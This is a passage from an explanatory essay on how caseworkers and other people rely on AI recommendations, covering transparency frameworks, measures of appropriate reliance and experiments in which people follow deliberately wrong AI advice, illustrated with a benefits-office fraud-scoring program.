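Such a record can grow too long to use. In pilot sessions for the interview study, the full record overwhelmed people, so the researchers showed only three earlier decisions, one at a time. An office with thousands of past flags would need a rule for choosing which three to show, and that rule could mislead users. Seeing three successful overturns would give them a very different impression from seeing three that the office later regretted.

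Managers could also use the record to monitor the people named in it. The analyst who liked the idea of sharing risk and valued the record for audits also warned of "a dark side" in organisations that love to watch their staff. The caseworker's supervisor could read her comments, so the caseworker might start writing them to protect herself. Leaving out the names would help, but although participants ranked "who" only third, several of them wanted to contact the colleague who had made a decision, and they would need a name to do so. A reasonable compromise would be to let caseworkers see each other's names and give managers only the totals, although this depends on managers keeping to it.

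### When the system describes its own users

Exposure is a bigger problem when the system describes the staff themselves. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) discuss software that mines a company's documents, emails and chats to work out who knows about what. An employee who uses it to find an expert sees how it presents her colleagues, and may wonder how it presents her to them. These descriptions can be badly distorted. In an English-speaking company, the software might overlook a leading specialist who writes in Japanese and present a less knowledgeable colleague who writes in English as the expert, so that colleague gets all the questions.

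Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, distinguish three dimensions of transparency:

- **System transparency** covers how the software works, including what data it uses.
- **Procedural transparency** covers how the organisation uses the software, who sees its outputs and what norms apply.
- **Transparency of outcomes** covers what happens over time to the people, the organisation and the software itself.

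The distinction applies well to the fraud program. The 1.2 for a missing payslip is part of the system, and the manager's reason for choosing 0.6 is part of the procedure. The outcomes would include how many families lost their payments and later turned out to be honest. An office could publish the full details of the system without disclosing anything about the procedure or the outcomes.

Much of the paper is about how transparency can backfire. If employees learn that the software ranks experts by the number of documents they have written, some will write more and worse documents. Showing people the evidence about them can also be difficult, because it may include personnel files or other people's chats. An employee who hears that some of the evidence is private may wonder whether management is discussing her job. Even from a warning that the software gives only a partial view of someone's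 work, a manager learns that it gives some view, and may get the idea of using it for appraisals. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues therefore recommend both warning against such misuse and removing features that make it possible, such as reports on individuals.

The paper bases these predictions on a literature review and on experience inside one large company, and presents them as hypotheses for others to test. The prediction about gaming is plausible for benefits too. A dishonest claimant who knew the program's weights could forge a payslip or avoid reporting a change of address. If he knew about the scanner fault, he could blame it for a payslip he never sent. But the office can tell a claimant that his payslip is missing without publishing the weights, and it can ask for another copy without deciding who was at fault. The risk of gaming is also no reason to hide the scanner fault from the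 office's own caseworkers.

### Information that someone can act on

The warehouse worker knows better than anyone whether he posted a payslip. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) is mainly about people like him, about whom public bodies make decisions using AI. It adopts a distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where the intended audience can understand and use it.

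In their account, transparency is meaningful if somebody is technically able to produce it, it connects with the lived experience of the people affected, and it supports some possibility of action. Whether it does so depends on the audience. A freedom of information request may be useless to a single citizen who can't interpret the reply, yet valuable to a campaign group that can. An explanation written for doctors may mean little to the patient.

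The scanner fault could pass all three tests. The post room can compare the number of payslips it receives with the number that reach the files, and claimants know what they posted. But if the caseworker reports the problem and nobody has the job of fixing the scanner or adjusting the program, she will keep receiving wrong flags even though she knows their cause, and the office will have given her only nominal transparency.

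Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a case in which users produced the missing information themselves. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could not share information about the people who commissioned the work. A separate tool, Turkopticon, let them see how those people behaved, especially those who treated workers badly. Workers used it to press collectively for better jobs, and none of this required them to know how Amazon's software worked.

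A person can also contest a decision without fully understanding how a system reached it. The warehouse worker needs to be told about the flag, and someone has to be ready to answer him, but he can say "I sent you that payslip in April" without knowing about log-odds. When researchers in Finland held workshops on trustworthy public services, the needs that emerged included control over consent and review by a human. These are ways for a person to influence what happens, rather than explanations of a model.

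Murray-Rust and colleagues also separate explanations, which give facts, from justifications, which give reasons why a decision is acceptable. In the benefits office, "We chose 0.6 because it fills the investigators' week" explains the threshold. It is also a fair justification for using 0.6 to decide which files to investigate, since the office can't investigate them all. But a confirmed flag also stops a family's payments, and the investigators' capacity is no reason to do that. If the office hired more investigators, the manager would presumably lower the threshold, and more families would risk losing payments during an investigation. Once the caseworker knows where 0.6 came from, she can ask why payments have to stop when an investigation begins.

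### Experimenting with the system and asking other people

Designers of workplace technology were dealing with such problems long before current AI systems. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) compares eight rules of thumb from that tradition with 18 papers on principles for human-centred AI. Herrmann and others had earlier checked the eight rules against 306 problems from 13 cases in fields such as healthcare and manufacturing. More than a fifth of the problems they assigned to a rule concerned visibility, meaning whether people could see how work was progressing and whether it had succeeded. Only one of the cases involved AI, so the extension of the rules to AI rests mostly on argument.

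Herrmann's revised rule requires more than an account of the model. Users should also be able to see the workflow around the system, including the steps that follow their own, and to experiment with the system to learn how it behaves. They should know whose interests shaped its design, training and selection, because this could reveal a motive for bias or misuse. If the supplier's fee rose with the number of flags, for example, the caseworker would have a reason to ask how many flags the office needed.

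She could easily experiment by changing one fact at a time in a test copy of the claim, such as whether the payslip is on file, and watching what happens to the score. Herrmann extends the idea to interrupting a system, and prefers temporary, limited interventions to switching it off, which can be risky if some of the people involved don't know about it. For two weeks, while someone repairs the scanner, the office could suspend only the flags that depend on a missing payslip.

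Herrmann also argues that people should supply part of the explanation. A user who doesn't understand an output should be able to ask a data analyst, a developer or an expert in the field. Discussions of explanation software tend to neglect this, although a colleague can answer follow-up questions that the designers didn't anticipate. But colleagues can be wrong. Users develop informal theories about how a system works, and a confident, experienced colleague could convince a whole office that the program is biased against people who move house. The caseworker can test such a claim if she can experiment with the system, so the two proposals work better together.

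If the caseworker handles forty flags in a seven-hour day, she has about ten minutes to consider all of this for each one. *Sensemaking AI* (Comes, 2026) reviews 101 papers on human-centred AI and argues that the field pays too little attention to time pressure and to how groups interpret a situation together. Under pressure, people may overlook information or fail to act on it. This is a good reason to keep most organisational facts off the screen for individual claims. The caseworker needs to learn the origin of the threshold only once, and a notice about the scanner fault can go to everyone on the day it is discovered. Only her colleagues' comments and the claimant's own post need to appear with the file.

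We do not yet know whether she would then make better decisions. The interview study measured prices and confidence, while Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Murray-Rust and Herrmann offer frameworks and questions for designers. A proper test would give one group of caseworkers the score and its explanation, give another group the organisational facts as well, and compare their decisions on old claims for which investigators had already established the truth. It should include some claims that colleagues had wrongly overturned, to see which caseworkers copied those mistakes. For now, the case for showing caseworkers these facts is that it lets them ask questions they otherwise could not.

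| What the caseworker needs to see | Who holds it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| How much each feature added to the score | The program's developers | Deciding which facts in the file to check first |
| How many payslips the scanner loses | The post room | Asking the claimant for another copy, and the developers for a lower weight |
| Why the threshold is 0.6 and what a confirmed flag sets off | The fraud manager | Asking whether payments should stop before an investigation |
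| What colleagues did with similar flags, and why | Colleagues and the case records | Copying a useful check, or spotting a fault that no single file reveals |
| What later emerged about the claimants | Investigators, for confirmed flags; nobody yet, for overturned ones | Learning which decisions were right |
| Who chose the program, and for what purpose | Senior managers and the supplier | Questioning what the office uses it for |
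| Who can change the program or repair the scanner | The team that runs the program, and the building's managers | Getting a reported fault fixed |

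## When is relying on a recommendation appropriate, and how is that measured?

Following advice is a good idea only when the advice is right. A benefits office that wants to know whether its caseworker uses the fraud program well could ask her how much she trusts it or count how often she agrees with it. Both measures are easy to collect, and researchers have often used one or the other, but neither accounts for whether the program's advice was right.

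### Trust scores and agreement rates

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire tended to take an AI system's advice more often. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with trust scores accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the evidence behind the advice tended to report lower trust. One of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An office that tried to raise its trust scores might therefore discourage the people who check.

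*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) found that people who trusted a tool more accepted more of its correct advice but also more of its wrong advice. So a higher trust score could be good or bad, depending on how often the tool is wrong.

Agreement with a recommendation is a behaviour, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance from it when the person's first decision already matched the advice.

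### Two ratios and a hundred claims

Schemmer and colleagues therefore look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. Underreliance lowers the first of their two ratios, and overreliance lowers the second:

- **Share corrected** (Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right, the proportion in which she switched to the right answer.
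- **Share held** (relative self-reliance): of the cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong, the proportion in which she kept her answer.

Suppose the office tests the caseworker on 100 old claims, some flagged and some not. Investigators have already determined which of them were fraudulent. She reads each file and writes down "fraud" or "no fraud", then sees the program's recommendation and decides again.

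| Her first answer | Recommendation | Claims | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds on 4, gives way on 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches on 15, refuses on 5 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her share corrected is 15/20 = 0.75 and her share held is 4/10 = 0.40. She gets 70 claims right alone and 79 with the program's help, while the program alone gets 80. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would get 90 and miss only the ten on which she and the program give the same wrong answer.

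The comparison with the program comes down to the claims on which they disagreed. She caught four of its errors but refused five of its right recommendations. In general, Schemmer and colleagues show, a pair does better than the tool alone only if

share held × claims where only the person is right > (1 − share corrected) × claims where only the tool is right

Here the left side is 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.25 × 20 = 5. If she had kept her own answer on six claims instead of four, the pair would have got 81 right, more than either member alone.

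All this assumes she never changes her mind when the program agrees with her. That is probably nearly true for yes-or-no questions. In a small pre-study for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of ten students changed a decision that the advice confirmed. But when there are more than two possible answers, the person and the tool can give different wrong answers, and neither ratio covers those cases.

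The example also shows that the same agreement rate can go with very different numbers of right answers. Her final answer matched the program's on 91 claims, and on 21 of these she had switched to it. If she had switched on a different 21, the agreement rate would still have been 91 per cent, but she could have had anywhere from 71 to 89 right answers.

### Ability to discriminate and willingness to switch

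Many people in experiments are more stubborn than this caseworker. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting deepfakes. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80 per cent of the cases where they were right.

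These people's share held of 0.80 is double the caseworker's 0.40, but they may just have been less willing to switch, rather than better at recognising wrong advice. Signal detection theory, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends for this purpose, separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion is how much evidence someone requires before acting. Here, d′ can be estimated by converting the proportions of right and wrong advice that a person adopts to z-scores on the normal curve, then subtracting the second from the first. The caseworker adopted 75 per cent of the right advice and 60 per cent of the wrong, so her d′ is 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42. The people in Berger's datasets adopted 34 and 20 per cent, which gives −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43. On this rough calculation, which treats the pooled averages as if they came from one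 person, they told right advice from wrong about as well as she did.

People's reluctance to follow the advice reduced their accuracy because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were too poor at telling good advice from bad and followed the advice too seldom. Using the recorded decisions, they also simulated an arrangement in which the person and the AI judge independently and a second person decides when they disagree. This arrangement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate and didn't require anyone to evaluate advice. But it was worse at stopping the AI's errors, and it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

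The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, has a similar problem. Participants who received advice without explanations had a share corrected of 0.30 and a share held of 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice. But that figure means they adopted 28 per cent of the wrong advice, and they adopted only 30 per cent of the right advice, so they could barely tell the two apart and mostly kept their first answers.

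Researchers should therefore report both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the share corrected and lowered the share held. A combined score can hide such differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

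### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

The caseworker's results seem to support contradictory advice. She and the program together did worse than the program alone, so perhaps she should follow it more, but she also accepted six of the ten wrong recommendations she could have resisted, so perhaps she should follow it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) trace such contradictions to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which doesn't separate how often a person follows a tool from how well she judges when to follow it.

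They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the tool when the two disagree. For the caseworker it is 21/30, or 0.70. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, draws the best possible conclusions from it, and chooses between her first answer and the tool's. The calculation has four steps:

1. The baseline is the better of the person and the tool alone, here 80.
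2. The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score. If the files always reveal who is right, this is 90.
3. Now force the ideal decision-maker to follow the program exactly as often as the caseworker did, on 21 of the 30 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker would accept all 20 right recommendations and one wrong one, and score 89.
4. The caseworker scored 79. Of the 11 claims she lost against the benchmark, one is due to following the program too often (reliance loss) and ten to following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

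Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which gives 0.1 and 1.0. Telling the caseworker to be a little more sceptical would therefore achieve almost nothing. She needs to get better at recognising which recommendations to doubt, for example by learning that four-weekly pay can look like undeclared income.

The result depends on which of the program's errors can be detected from the files. Suppose that only six of its ten errors can be, and that the other four look just like claims the program gets right. The ideal decision-maker would then follow the program on 24 of the 30 disagreements and get 86 claims right. The caseworker followed it on 21, which is too few by that standard. Nobody could work this out from her two ratios alone.

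Guo and colleagues reanalysed several well-known experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the American law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. The participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained hardly anything from the human answers, so participants could not reasonably have been expected to do better than the AI.

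The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different document. Treating each recorded outcome as something the ideal decision-maker could have known sets the benchmark too high, so Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate. They also concede that a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

### Weight of advice

The framework covers a choice between two answers, but some recommendations are numbers, and people can settle somewhere in between. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

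weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the caseworker estimates that the office has overpaid a claimant by £400, the program suggests £900, and she settles on £550. She has moved £150 of the £500 between the two figures, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. In a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI, the average weight was about 0.54.

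The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. If the caseworker first says £890, sees £900 and settles on £860, her weight of advice is −3. Researchers therefore often cut values off at 0 and 1 or leave out cases where the gap is small. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does both in one of its analyses. Rosbach and colleagues warn that cutting off the extremes can mask the true size of the effect.

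A more basic limitation is that the formula leaves out the true overpayment, so the weight of advice measures how much the recommendation influenced the caseworker, but not whether that influence was good. If the true overpayment was £900, she changed her estimate too little, and if it was £400, she should not have changed it at all.

### What researchers have measured so far

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and found three views of what the term means. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, comparing the advice with the final decision without considering the person's first answer. Another ten used the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took a "dominance" view, considering every combination of first answer, advice and final answer to judge whether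 the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful.

The reported rate of overreliance depends heavily on the measure chosen. On the traditional view, the caseworker overrelied on 16 of the program's 20 wrong recommendations, or 80 per cent, which includes the ten claims she would have got wrong anyway. The ratios leave out those ten claims, and she gave way on six of the other ten, or 60 per cent. She gave up a right answer for the program's wrong one on 6 per cent of all claims. Rosbach and colleagues report a 7 per cent rate of automation bias among 28 pathology experts, meaning that the experts gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. Comparing that figure with an overreliance rate of 60 per cent from another study could easily mislead a reader.

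In the review, interventions meant to improve reliance helped in 7 studies, hurt in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6. These counts show that not every reasonable-looking aid helps, but they don't show how well interventions work on average, because the studies tested different interventions and measured them differently. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, often crowd workers on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system, so the studies are weak evidence about a caseworker with years of practice.

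Most of the experiments also made people answer before they saw the advice. As Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, this changes the task, because someone who has committed to an answer may be better prepared to spot an error or more inclined to defend it. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the unaided and the aided estimates, which should weaken that effect. But people who judge the same image twice sometimes give different answers even without advice.

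### Luck, near-perfect tools and bad reasons

Both ratios depend on how a decision turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is the wrong standard. They imagine a tool giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by that standard it was appropriate to follow the advice in only one case, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the tool when it can be expected to do better than the person using it.

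They are right about single decisions, and a supervisor shouldn't reprimand the caseworker over one unlucky claim. Luck matters less over hundreds of claims. It still keeps even an excellent caseworker's ratios below 1, but the office can compare two groups who worked on the same claims.

Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and a tool that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure, she should follow the tool, even if it turns out to have made one of its rare mistakes. At forty claims a day, she would meet such a mistake about once a decade. Although her reliance on the tool would be appropriate, her approval would be almost worthless as a safeguard.

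With a less accurate tool, the caseworker can do better than always deferring to it if she can recognise when it fails. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. Similarly, the caseworker could rely on the tool except in months with two paydays, when it fails.

Advice can also be right for bad reasons. Suppose the program flags a man because the scanner lost his payslip, and he also has a secret second job that left no trace in his file. The caseworker finds out about the payslip, sees no other sign of fraud and overturns the flag. Judged by the outcome, she underrelied, and a colleague who confirmed the flag without reading the file did better. Her decision was still more reasonable. However, a bad reason doesn't prove that a recommendation is wrong, and as Fok and Weld note, a person who finds a bad reason still has to solve the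 problem from scratch. If she had overturned the flag without checking the rest of the file, she would have made a mistake too.

### Complementary performance as a standard

Fok and Weld prefer to judge a person and a tool by their combined results. Complementary performance means that the two together do better than either does alone, and Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if it achieves this. To show why behaviour alone is not enough, Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. Their tool is right only 10 per cent of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. Avery's expected accuracy with the tool is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent. Both rely on the tool almost perfectly, but Avery is the better choice for the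 task.

The caseworker and the program together narrowly fail this standard, with 79 right answers against the program's 80 alone. But that comparison counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the four errors she caught would have stopped payments to honest families, and she let five frauds through by refusing five right recommendations. If the office thinks that wrongly stopping a family's payments is twice as bad as missing a fraud, her catches gain eight points and her refusals lose five, so the pair does better than the program. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, which allows for such differences, but somebody still has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

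Some questions have no single right answer. Whether a claimant committed fraud is a matter of fact, but whether his family should lose its income during the investigation is partly a matter of values. On the second question, the caseworker's initial answer can't be counted as wrong, as the ratios require, and nobody can say whether she and the program together do better than either alone. Raees and Papangelis see a similar problem with generative AI, whose outputs often have no fixed truth to compare them with.

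Agreement is a poor substitute here too, because Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* that people facing a moral dilemma most often chose to consult an adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. For such questions, the office could check whether the caseworker got the facts right, whether she treats similar families alike, and whether she can give the claimant reasons she would accept in his place.

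## How readily do people follow wrong recommendations?

How often people follow wrong advice depends a lot on the task and on whether they ever find out that the advice was wrong. In one recent experiment, people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers 73 per cent of the time. In another, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently wrong chatbot only 21 per cent of the time.

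### Early experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Some of them had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They made errors of omission, missing events that the computer failed to point out, and errors of commission, following its recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the computer did better on the monitoring part of the task. In the benefits office, the caseworker commits an error of commission if she confirms a flag despite a payslip in the file that clears the claimant. She can do little about omissions because she sees only flagged claims.

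People can also rely too little on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had first seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. This became known as algorithm aversion. In contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what they called algorithm appreciation. People gave the same advice more weight if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

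Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong recommendations. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80 and 20 per cent.

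### How aversion and overreliance can both be real

Dietvorst's participants saw a forecaster's mistakes before choosing whether to rely on it, whereas Logg's mostly took advice without knowing how accurate the algorithm was. The same person could trust a tool too much at first and too little after seeing it fail.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people's reliance on a language model started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For some people it argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after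 each conversation went on to follow the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent.

Without that feedback, the unhelpful model still persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent, but the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. In the first two experiments, the final question was the one the participant had been least sure about, so people had little reason to keep their answers. But the caseworker is in much the same position as the group without feedback, because nobody investigates the claims she clears.

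People can also follow a tool too rarely overall and still follow it when it is wrong. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, a researcher described an experiment in which an AI system was more accurate than most of the radiologists who used it. The radiologists gave its assessments too little weight, but when the system was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate.

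How readily people follow AI advice also depends on the subject. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), people preferred an AI system's ethical advice in 27 per cent of dilemmas at first and in 47 per cent once its quality was evident. When the researchers hid the source, the figure rose to 53.7 per cent. So some aversion to AI advice remained even when people could see that the advice was good.

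### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

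| Results included | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing text | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can hand over to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then has to choose between the two decisions.

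Whether the person or the AI is better at the task seems to matter more. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

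A simpler reason may also be that a person has little to add to a much better tool, as Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews suggested. This is discouraging for human oversight, because AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023 and now outperform people at more tasks. But Vaccaro and colleagues considered only the outcomes that researchers had measured, mostly accuracy. An office might have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved even if its decisions become somewhat less accurate.

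Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They found that only ten of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants were told whether their answers were right. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17).

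Neither figure is clearly different from zero. None of the ten papers had randomly assigned feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The experiments by Jones and colleagues are better evidence on the effect of feedback, because one of them varied feedback, which made a large difference to whom people followed. These experiments did not test whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

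More recent medical trials broadly agree with the meta-analysis. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians' accuracy also rose substantially with real AI advice, though they occasionally gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

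### Film questions that the AI got wrong

The medical trials used advice of ordinary quality. Many other experiments plant errors, because researchers would otherwise have to wait a long time to see how people respond to one. In the work by Marcoccia, Shaw and Nave, Vinas, Sabour and Goulas described below, the researchers gave at least some participants advice they had made or chosen to be wrong. These studies show how people respond to bad advice, but they don't measure the error rate in ordinary use. If a tool is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and people accept 70 per cent of its errors, they will make 1.4 wrong decisions per 100 cases because of it. This calculation assumes that people catch the same share of errors whether errors are rare or common, but they may well check less if a tool hardly ever fails.

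In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

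In one of the five experiments, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent of the time with access to it. Across the conditions without financial incentives, the share of correct answers was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Confidence, measured in one experiment, averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. When the advice appeared automatically, as the fraud score does on the caseworker's screen, the share of declined answers fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

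Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has forgotten the colour of a football shirt has some reason to use a definite answer. The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out.

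Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and paid nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that reminded people of this before every question, those without AI were right 27 per cent of the time, declined 41 per cent and so were wrong 32 per cent. Those with AI were right 16 per cent of the time, declined 8 per cent and so were wrong 76 per cent. On these averages, people would lose 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

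The incentives helped a little. With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often, and those with access to it got more answers right. Larger stakes might help more.

The results also depend on the choice of model. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Participants who followed one of these models just as readily would probably have scored higher than people without AI. They would also have had even less practice at noticing its errors.

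### Cognitive surrender

The film questions mostly test memory, so a participant who doubted the AI often had nothing to check it against. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* used reasoning problems, which people can check for themselves. In an example given by Gizmodo, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100. The right answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100.

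Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong by design. Compared with the level without AI, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when someone adopts an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. People accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Kyle Orland's report for Ars Technica, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

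The 73 per cent figure overstates the harm. Many people get these problems wrong without help, and accuracy fell by only 15 points, which suggests that many of those who failed to check a wrong answer and accepted it would have got the problem wrong anyway.

Time pressure and rewards for accuracy changed how well people did overall, but wrong advice still made them less accurate. People were more likely to follow it if they trusted AI more, had lower fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thinking less. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy thinking resisted persuasion better.

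### Physicians whose patients contradicted the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experience with patients would teach 223 physicians that an AI system was wrong. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

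In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups (70 − 20), but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

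In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the other, although the correct rating for both was 0.

Their own treatment decisions help explain this. On average, they treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered. They treated 11 of the other patients, of whom about 8 recovered. The recovery rates are about the same, but anyone who counts successes instead of comparing rates will think the drug works better in the first group. They also left about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to make it obvious that such patients recover without the drug. The benefits office's evidence is similarly lopsided. Because the office investigates only confirmed flags,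 every fraud it discovers seems to support the program.

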